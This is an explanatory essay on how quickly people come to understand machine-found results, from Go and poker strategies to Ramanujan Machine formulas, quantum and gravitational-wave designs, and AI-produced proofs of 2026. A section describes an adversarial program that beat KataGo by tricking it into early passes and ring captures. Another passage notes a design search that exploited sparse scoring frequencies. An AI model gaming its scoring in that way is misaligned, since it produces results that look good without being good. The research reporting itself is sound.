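Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional games up to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. They attribute the rise to learning from AI, but the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so something else probably contributed. In balanced positions, people make more errors as the middle of the game goes on. Professionals now enter tangled positions like those that programs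 create, but handle them less well than the programs do.

### A weakness in KataGo

People have also learned a strategy that works only against machines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. When the researchers barred KataGo from such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games, so its success counts as explained by the early passes.

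They then trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, sometimes until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when it was set to play far better than any person, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, who see that the ring is in danger.

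Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs this way. This is strong evidence that people understand the strategy, because Pelrine could carry it out against replies that were not in the recorded games, and it worked on programs that the attacker had never trained against. The strategy therefore counts as "absorbed", with almost no delay.

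People can reliably exploit KataGo's misjudgment of the ring, but nobody knows what in the network causes it. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the ring. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer and differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. This locates the error but doesn't explain it. KataGo's developers have added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024.

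### Understanding a strategy without adopting it

Game records can also understate what players understand. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by betting many times the amount already in the pot. Experts had avoided such bets because weak players make them badly. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that these bets put an opponent with the second-best possible hand in a very difficult position, and that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Experts could have worked out the reason years earlier, but they had no example to prompt them to look for it.

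Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk. When it played Germany, it built mostly ships and left its border with France weakly defended. The expert player Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this worked because most French players saw a German navy as no threat and left Germany alone. Zijlstra has adopted parts of the program's style, such as fighting for safer regions instead of defending home territory. Zijlstra suspects that the full German opening would improve an experienced player's average result, but does not play it because it would sometimes throw away a good game.

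## Counts over whole collections of machine-found results

People remember move 37 and the ST5 antenna because they were strange, and strange designs may be harder to explain than most. Some searches have published all their successful results as a collection, so anyone can count how many of those results, including the dull ones, have been explained.

### How the Ramanujan Machine finds formulas

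The Ramanujan Machine is a set of programs from the Technion in Israel that look for formulas for constants such as π and e. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019) described the first results in *The Ramanujan Machine*. Most are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. For example,

4/(3π − 8) = 3 − (1 · 1)/(6 − (2 · 3)/(9 − (3 · 5)/(12 − …))).

Cutting the fraction off after the 3, the 6, the 9 and the 12 gives 3, 2.833, 2.8125 and 2.809. The exact value is about 2.8075.

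The main search calculates many simple expressions that contain π, such as 4/(3π − 8), and stores the first few digits of each in a table. It then calculates continued fractions whose terms follow simple polynomials and looks up each value in the table. When two values match, the program calculates both to many more digits, which exposes almost all coincidences. A formula that passes this check is very probably true, but the program does not prove or explain it, so the project calls its results conjectures.

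### How many conjectures people proved

The April 2020 version of the paper lists 43 formulas as new. By then, less than a year after the first report, 24 of them had proofs. The other 19 did not, but 16 of those came from a later search, so mathematicians had had little time to work on them.

Yamamoto (2024), of a Tokyo high school, proved 38 of the project's conjectures in *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*. These include 12 of the remaining 19, which brings the total proved to at least 36 of 43 (84%) in under five years.

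Yamamoto's main result covers 31 conjectures at once. Every continued fraction has a recurrence, a rule that gives each number in a sequence from the previous two:

y(n + 1) = a(n) y(n) + b(n) y(n − 1).

Here a(n) stands for the leading numbers (3, 6, 9 and so on in the example) and b(n) for the numerators, which are negative if the fraction subtracts them. Yamamoto turned the recurrence into a differential equation and solved it for

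a(n) = (n + 1)(n + 1 + α)(n + 1 + β) − n(n + α)(n + β)

b(n) = −2n(n + α)(n + β)(n + γ),

where α, β and γ can be almost any numbers. If all three are 0, then a(n) = 3n² + 3n + 1 and b(n) = −2n⁴, and the continued fraction equals 1/(2G). G is Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, or about 0.916. Two more equations show how the value changes when α goes up by 2 or γ by 1, so one solved case leads to many others. In this way Yamamoto proved 22 formulas for Catalan's constant, eight for π² and one for the logarithm of 2. These 31 count as "principle found", since anyone can choose new values of α, β and γ and write down another formula.

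For the other seven, Yamamoto used Petkovšek's algorithm, which looks for a simple exact solution to a recurrence. For one formula for the logarithm of 2, the solution is y(n) = 2ⁿ(n + 2)n!, which turns the continued fraction into an ordinary series that mathematicians can sum. This proves the formula but doesn't predict others. A count of proofs therefore mixes results that people can derive from a rule with results they have only confirmed.

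According to the undated results page on the Ramanujan Machine website, the search found the Catalan formulas in May 2020, so a general proof took almost four years. Five of the seven separate proofs concern formulas that combine values of the Riemann zeta function. The project found formulas of this kind in June 2022, 21 months before Yamamoto's paper. These delays may have occurred because few people were trying, since Yamamoto's methods were decades old. In *On Catalan Constant Continued Fractions*, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022) had already shown how to generate infinitely many formulas for G, but they did not claim them as theorems because they had no full proof.

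The count of 36 is a minimum, because the Ramanujan Machine website carries suggested proofs of several more formulas. Anyone can submit a proof there and visitors vote on it, which is a much weaker check than a referee's report. The site's results page is also unreliable, since it still describes most of the Catalan formulas as unproven.

Some formulas that seem new were already known. In March 2021 two contributors reported a formula, and a month later the Ramanujan Machine team found an equivalent one in the appendix of a book on continued fractions.

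### One object behind many formulas

The Technion group also tried to find out why its formulas existed. In *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023), Elimelech, David and colleagues started from hundreds of the machine's formulas for e, generalized them into families with adjustable numbers, and found that the families fit into a structure they called a conservative matrix field.

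Such a field is like a grid on which each step multiplies a running total by a small matrix. The matrix depends on the position (x, y) and on whether the step goes right (R) or up (U). The matrices satisfy

R(x, y) U(x + 1, y) = U(x, y) R(x, y + 1),

so going right and then up gives the same total as going up and then right. By extension, the total depends only on where a path starts and ends. Walking forever in one direction gives a sequence of fractions that approaches the constant, and different directions give different formulas. This explanation came four years after the machine's first report.

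In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) tested how many known formulas for π come from one such field. They searched 455,050 papers, used language models to pick out possible formulas and turn them into code, and kept the 385 that calculated π. Rewriting these in a standard form left 153 distinct formulas. They then used an algorithm to look for exact transformations between these, proving relations among 360 of the 385 formulas (94%) and showing that 166 (43%) come from a single three-dimensional field.

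One of the machine's first formulas for π was

4/(π − 2) = 3 + (1 · 3)/(5 + (2 · 4)/(7 + (3 · 5)/(9 + …))).

The algorithm proved it equivalent to one that Gauss published in 1813:

4/π = 1 + 1²/(3 + 2²/(5 + 3²/(7 + …))).

The 385 formulas include many that people found, some of them centuries ago, so the figures of 94% and 43% do not measure how often people explain machine-found results. Also, a proven relation between two formulas explains one only as well as mathematicians understand the other. The 166 formulas are better explained, because the field can also produce new ones. Raz and colleagues used it to generate 1,693. By a measure that adjusts for the length of each step, the best of these converged twice as fast as any existing formula they had placed in the field.

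### Melvin and path identity

Physicists have also used computers to design experiments. Melvin, a program published in 2016 by Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna, combined standard optical parts, calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce, and kept the useful arrangements. Krenn told Scientific American in 2021 that one design seemed impossible at first and looked like the result of a bug.

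Physicists drew a general method from that design for entangling photons, or linking them so that they share a single quantum state. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. When a laser shines on certain crystals, they occasionally emit a pair of photons, one along each of two paths. Suppose one path from the first crystal passes through a second crystal and then overlaps one of the second crystal's paths. A photon on the shared path carries no trace of which crystal it came from, and its partner is in a superposition of the two places it could be.

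With four crystals and four paths, this method can entangle four photons. Crystals 1 and 2 together put one photon in each path, and so do crystals 3 and 4. Other combinations don't, for example because crystals 1 and 3 would put two photons in path c and none in path b. The physicist keeps only the events with one photon in each path, and nothing in those events reveals which two crystals fired. If crystals 1 and 2 emit horizontally polarized photons (H) and crystals 3 and 4 vertically polarized ones (V), the result is the entangled state

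(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)/√2.

Physicists can use this rule to design experiments without Melvin, so the design reached "principle found" within about a year. Overlapping photon paths had been known since the early 1990s, but Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues noted that nobody had studied them as a way to create entanglement. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) demonstrated the idea in the laboratory, and the review *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021) called it a "sleeping beauty". Members of the original group took part in both, so neither is evidence that outsiders had taken up the idea.

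Path identity is a single famous case. Melvin produced many other designs, and nobody seems to have counted the ones that physicists learned something from.

### A hundred quantum experiments

A later program, PyTheus, produced the 100 designs in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022). The program represents an experiment as a network, with points for photon paths and lines for possible sources of photon pairs. It starts with many lines and removes those the experiment doesn't need, so people have fewer parts to explain.

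Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues write that researchers "can often readily conceptualize" the designs, but nobody seems to have published how many of the 100 have been explained. Three of the group, Arlt, Ruiz-Gonzalez and Krenn, explained one recurring pattern in a separate 2022 paper. In this pattern, which they named Halo, several pair sources act together like a single source of more than two photons. The physicist Rithvik has since written software that analyzes such networks automatically, described in *A Modular PyTheus Quantum Network Interpreter* (2025).

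### A zoo of gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves very slightly stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam between two perpendicular 4 km arms and comparing the returning light. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better detector layouts.

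Their search started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable parameters. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the grid could turn into a vast range of layouts. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found dozens of designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even when Voyager's settings were optimized for the same task. The paper gives the total as 50, but its breakdown by type adds up to 59, and one caption also gives 59.

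The physicists examined several of the best designs and simplified and explained three. Most of the designs they examined send a separate laser into each arm instead of splitting one laser between them. The beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner, which has two exits. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two exits, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror over one exit makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other.

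Krenn and colleagues also tested parts of their explanations. In the design for detecting supernovae, light bounces between two 10-gram mirrors and pushes on them. They simulated the same layout with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move, and found that the push amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. In the general-purpose design, light leaking from a 3 km chamber back into the detector improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4 compared with a sealed chamber. The third design, for studying merged neutron stars, was the least intuitive, and the simplified version they explained is only half as sensitive as the original.

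The physicists explained three of the 59 designs, or about 5%. They chose a few promising designs to explain and published the rest for others to study, so the other 56 shouldn't be counted as failed attempts. Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the physicists tested their explanations with the same simulator that scored the designs. The unexplained designs therefore don't even count as "verified". The simulated scores do need checking, because when the physicists scored designs at too few frequencies, the search produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

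### Different judges and standards

| Collection | Results | Explained | Who judged | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formulas in the Ramanujan Machine paper | 43 | At least 36 | Mathematicians who published proofs | A proof, with or without a general rule |
| Published formulas for π | 385 | 166 | An algorithm | An exact derivation from one matrix field |
| PyTheus experiments | 100 | No count | The designers | Researchers can grasp the idea |
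| Gravitational-wave detectors | 59 (or 50) | 3 | The designers | The role of each main part, with some simulated tests |

The gap between 84% for the machine's formulas and 5% for the detectors is partly due to these standards. A formula counts once someone proves it, even if the proof gives little insight, while a detector counts only if someone has worked out what its parts do. Effort also differed, since anyone with the right mathematics can try to prove a short formula, and the Ramanujan Machine project asked the public to do so. Explaining a detector takes specialized software and knowledge of quantum noise.

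### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicines provide a larger collection for comparison. Chemists found many of them by chance or by screening, which means testing large numbers of compounds and keeping those that work. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) reported that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body or microbe that the drug acts on), and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. Pharmacologists make these judgments from laboratory evidence, and knowing a drug's target is usually closer to "mechanism traced" than to "principle found".

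The delay can last decades. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and 72 years passed before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Nobody could have given this explanation before the 1930s, when scientists first identified prostaglandins.

Drugs are an imperfect comparison for optimizer-discovered designs. An aspirin molecule has only 21 atoms, and most of what needed explaining was in the human body. For many newer drugs, chemists started with a known target and looked for a molecule to act on it, so part of the explanation came before the drug. The share of drugs that have been explained is therefore higher than it would be if all drugs had been found by screening or chance. Approved drugs also attract far more money and research than a formula for Catalan's constant does.

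Software can now shorten the search for a drug's target. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* describes how an ordinary screen found the antibiotic enterololin, announced in 2025, although people sometimes describe the drug as AI-found. Jonathan Stokes's group at McMaster University tested about 11,000 molecules on a gut bacterium linked to inflammatory bowel disease, then narrowed them down by size, chemical properties and earlier findings.

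AI helped explain how the antibiotic enterololin works. The model DiffDock predicted that it attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria use to move fatty proteins towards their outer membrane. The researchers then grew bacteria that resisted the drug and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE, as the prediction implied. McMaster said this work took six months and cost $60,000, compared with up to two years and $2 million for a typical study. Enterololin reached "mechanism traced" with a delay of zero because the explanation came out with the drug. But the group had a head start, since it already knew that abaucin, an antibiotic it had found earlier, acts on the same pathway.

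## The AI proofs of 2026 and who understands them

Whoever proved a theorem could normally explain the argument, so mathematicians, unlike the doctors who prescribed aspirin, seldom had to rely on a result that nobody could explain. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics, and computers confirmed some of the proofs before any person understood them.

### Tao's stages and the four grades

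Tao divides the solving of a problem into five stages, which roughly match the grades of explanation.

| Stage | What happens | Highest grade it can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or a program writes a candidate proof | None |
| Verification | Referees or a checker such as Lean confirm every step | Verified |
| Exposition | Someone writes the argument so that other mathematicians can follow it | Mechanism traced |
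| Digestion | Mathematicians accept the result and use its ideas in their own work | Principle found, sometimes absorbed |
| Canonical form | Textbooks give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof" | Absorbed |

For a proof, "mechanism traced" means someone can say what each main step contributes and what would fail without it. "Principle found" means someone could rebuild the proof, or an equally good one, from its main ideas.

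A readable write-up does not guarantee either grade. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, and that readers use these signs to decide where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. They can also be so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. But the quality varies. In the second round of First Proof, a test that used ten unpublished research problems, referees judged both correctness and exposition. At least one of four AI systems passed on seven of the ten.

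Tao expects proofs to pile up between the stages. By August this had begun on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had offered to check. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

### An Erdős conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Erdős that had been open for 80 years. The disproof earns at least the grade "verified". A higher grade would require an explanation of why the conjecture fails, which a counterexample does not always provide.

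The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September OpenAI proved that it can. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* summarizes the result as showing that an outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed in finite time. There is also a Lean version of the proof.

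*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. A stronger theorem doesn't show that anyone understood the first proof, since the stronger theorem can be proved another way. Nobody seems to have published a full explanation of OpenAI's argument, so after about three months it remains at "verified".

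### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) described the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

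Later reports give slightly different figures. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, put the share with formal proofs at about a third, and the magazine counted 377 results. The shares may differ because some people counted problems and others counted papers or results.

Most of the results took little effort to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate that they took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time each. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published solutions to roughly 9% of them.

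Checking the Lean proofs also took little effort. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of them and verifying that they were consistent, without understanding any.

The release is a collection, like the Ramanujan Machine's formulas, so someone could count how many of its results now have an exposition by a person, but nobody seems to have published such a count. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described one result from the release as unlike other recent AI proofs because human experts had unpacked it. That suggests experts had unpacked very few of the other results within two weeks of the release.

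Readers of these proofs also have less help than usual. Tao notes that authors can help readers understand a proof faster by describing their insights and false starts, but only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried.

Some of the results also depend on one another. One of the best known is that no algorithm can always determine whether an equation made from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page proof of the new result relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader who wants to understand it has to learn three proofs.

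### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The result that experts unpacked is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. Its zeros are the inputs at which it equals 0. Apart from some well-understood ones at negative even numbers, they all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly ½.

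The zeros limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from a standard prediction by at most roughly x to the power θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the prediction for that count is off by at most roughly 10¹².

Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside the region between 0 and 1. OpenAI's paper proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Because the zeros are symmetric about ½, none has a real part below ⅛ either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the region. The error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ is now guaranteed to be at most roughly 10²¹. This bound is much weaker than the one the Riemann hypothesis would give, but still useful. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine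 that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result.

Number theorists were explaining the proof within 13 days of its release. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible, and it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Experts can therefore identify the main parts and explain what connects them, which is arguably enough to classify the proof as "mechanism traced".

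Radziwiłł and Dunn had two advantages. OpenAI had written the argument as a 199-page paper, not only as code, and the proof used techniques they had helped to invent. Holden was in a similar position when deriving FunSearch's cap set from one that mathematicians had studied for decades.

Other mathematicians used the theorem even sooner. A follow-up paper had appeared by 10 October, and four other papers in OpenAI's release cited the result. But citations alone are not evidence that anyone has understood the proof, because a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, as a chip designer can use one of Princeton's metal layouts from its data sheet.

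### Matrices, quantum computers and the permanent

Outsiders have also reconstructed part of OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method for very large matrices in October, and that outside researchers then proved for themselves that it works. With this method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 2^2.25, or 4.8, instead of 8 for the schoolbook method. Since the researchers could prove the result themselves, they presumably understood the method within two months. On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, which so far has only been "verified".

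People understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture even faster, making it the clearest case in 2026 of a famous AI proof understood almost at once. The conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated in 2009, implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in early November. That month, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

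A third result came with two proofs. The determinant of an n by n grid of numbers is a sum of products, some of them with minus signs. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. There are short ways to compute the determinant, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. Anthropic's says that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

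n^(c(log n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has ¼ in place of ⅓. The exponent grows without limit in both, so no fixed power of n is ever enough, but it grows very slowly. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is vastly more.

Each proof supports the other, so the result counts as "verified". Having two proofs may also help people explain the result, because they can look for what the proofs share. Sigmund and Hougaard similarly found their rule for photonic crystals by comparing many designs. After two weeks, it is too early to expect much of an explanation.

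### 17 million lines of Lean

On 20 November Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It also covers a generalized version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no paper. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

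The Lean community checked it in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests, which the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before the announcement:

- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it carefully.
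- The code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two independent tools compared them and found no difference.
- The proof has to be valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

One of the checkers processed the full proof in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Large proofs used to go far longer without a formal check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It eventually ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026.

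### What is known about the argument

Alpöge's note traces the proof back to a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves, where the aim is to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root 20 times over, there are at most 50 solutions.

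Being zero "20 times over" has no obvious meaning in a problem about whole numbers and primes. According to the note, Claude's decisive idea was to imitate repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group into a function attached to another. As the proof deals with more primes, the chain grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the sum over them.

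This describes the strategy but falls far short of explaining why it works. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Alpöge admits in a note to not having mastered large parts of it.

One difficulty in explaining the Riemann proof is that it draws on so many subjects. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. The software sorted steps by the names of files and results, and Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns readers to treat the classification with caution. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarizes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few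 people know all of it, so explaining the proof will probably take a team.

### A joke about length, and a much shorter version

Alpöge wrote in the note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. News reports repeated the figure. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

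That guess soon looked right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Outside mathematicians confirmed it within days. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six separate checkers accepted it.

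Sernau's group also released a version meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. A theorem can be well understood even if its Lean proof is long. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September, has some 13 million lines, but mathematicians have understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, they have to work backwards from the code to an explanation.

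### Attempts to explain it

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page second version the next day. Claude and two other AI systems helped to write it. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them. The Lean code does prove the theorem, so the conclusion is not in doubt, but readers still lack an account of the 13 hypotheses that they could follow without the code.

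McBurnett lists other attempts from the same ten days. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that specifies which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code. The company Axiom Math extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct.

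The extension shows that the proof contains a reusable method, but it would count towards "absorbed" only if people could apply the method without an AI system. AI also helped write the guides. The grade will rise once people have learned enough from them to explain the proof themselves.

By early December that had not happened. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Institute, which also offers $1 million for this problem, has not awarded the prize. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute said that its rules require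 more than a formal check, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. In effect, the prize requires more than a grade of "verified", which is the grade the proof still had on 6 December, 16 days after the announcement.

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, which is still not fully explained after ten years. But the Lean proof contains every step of the reasoning, so nobody has to guess at hidden causes, whereas AlphaGo left behind a move and an estimate of its chance of winning.

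Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler and thinks it is difficult because mathematicians don't yet have the right concepts. The Robbins proof offers some support for this, since part of its difficulty went away when Kauffman changed the notation. But that took four or five years, and the Robbins proof was far smaller.

### A 940-page manuscript from the same day

Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Landymore reports that Masullo had worked on the problem for more than a decade and released the draft early because of Anthropic's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo said the draft was far from ready.

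Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to Torres. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it sets out to prove.

Tao's stages need not come in order. Alpöge's proof had passed verification with almost no exposition. Masullo's manuscript had gone through a kind of exposition but had not passed verification, so it gets no grade, no matter how clearly a person could explain its strategy.

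### How AI-written proofs differ from human ones

The difficulty may come partly from how AI systems organize proofs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Mathlib, which people built. Aryal also included three smaller collections of AI-written proofs and two human research projects, and measured proof terms, the expressions that Lean checks.

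The main measure is how fully a proof reuses repeated arguments. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-step argument in five places. Writing it out each time takes 50 steps. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it five times, at one step per citation, takes 15. The available saving, or compression, is 35 steps. A proof that cites the lemma in four places but writes the argument out again in the fifth uses 10 + 4 + 10 = 24 steps, which saves 26 of the possible 35, or 74%. A proof that cites it in only two places uses 42 steps and saves 23%.

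Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the available compression, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automation, meaning commands that make Lean find routine steps itself. These commands can produce long, repetitive terms. For proofs without automation, the figures are 55% and 86%.

OpenAI's proofs also state many intermediate claims that do not shorten them. In the example, a proof that cited the lemma only once would take 11 steps, compared with 10 without the lemma. Aryal found that intermediate claims lengthen 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Such claims can still help a reader by marking stages in the argument, so they do not necessarily make a proof harder to follow.

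Some of Aryal's first impressions did not hold up under the controls. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, but mostly because they use more automation. They also seemed to contain more repetition that an author could remove, but with automation set aside, they were no more compressible than Mathlib's. The two sets of proofs still differ in how much of the possible shortening their authors do.

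A third result, from Aryal's comparison of the mix of logical steps in the two collections, is less secure. OpenAI's proofs differed from Mathlib 5.8 times as much as a random sample of Mathlib differed from the rest of the library. Allowing for automation reduces this ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9. Aryal did not control for subject, so some of the remaining difference may be because the two collections cover different mathematics.

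The comparison with Mathlib also favours the human side, because Mathlib's contributors review and rewrite one another's work so that others can build on it. This makes the library closer to Tao's canonical form than to a first draft, whereas OpenAI's proofs were new. A low figure may therefore partly reflect that a proof is at an early stage, and not only that an AI wrote it. Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof shows how much an AI system can shorten a first draft when asked. Aryal did not test whether people find proofs with more reuse easier to understand.

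### What a few weeks of follow-up can show

| Result | First report in 2026 | Grade by 6 December | Who has understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős conjecture | May | At least verified | Unclear |
| Navier–Stokes | September | Verified | No full explanation found |
| OpenAI's 372 problems | 6 October | About 42% checked in Lean | No published count |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Mechanism traced | Number theorists, within 13 days |
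| Faster matrix multiplication | October | Mechanism traced | Outside researchers, within two months |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | Mechanism traced | Experts, within the month |
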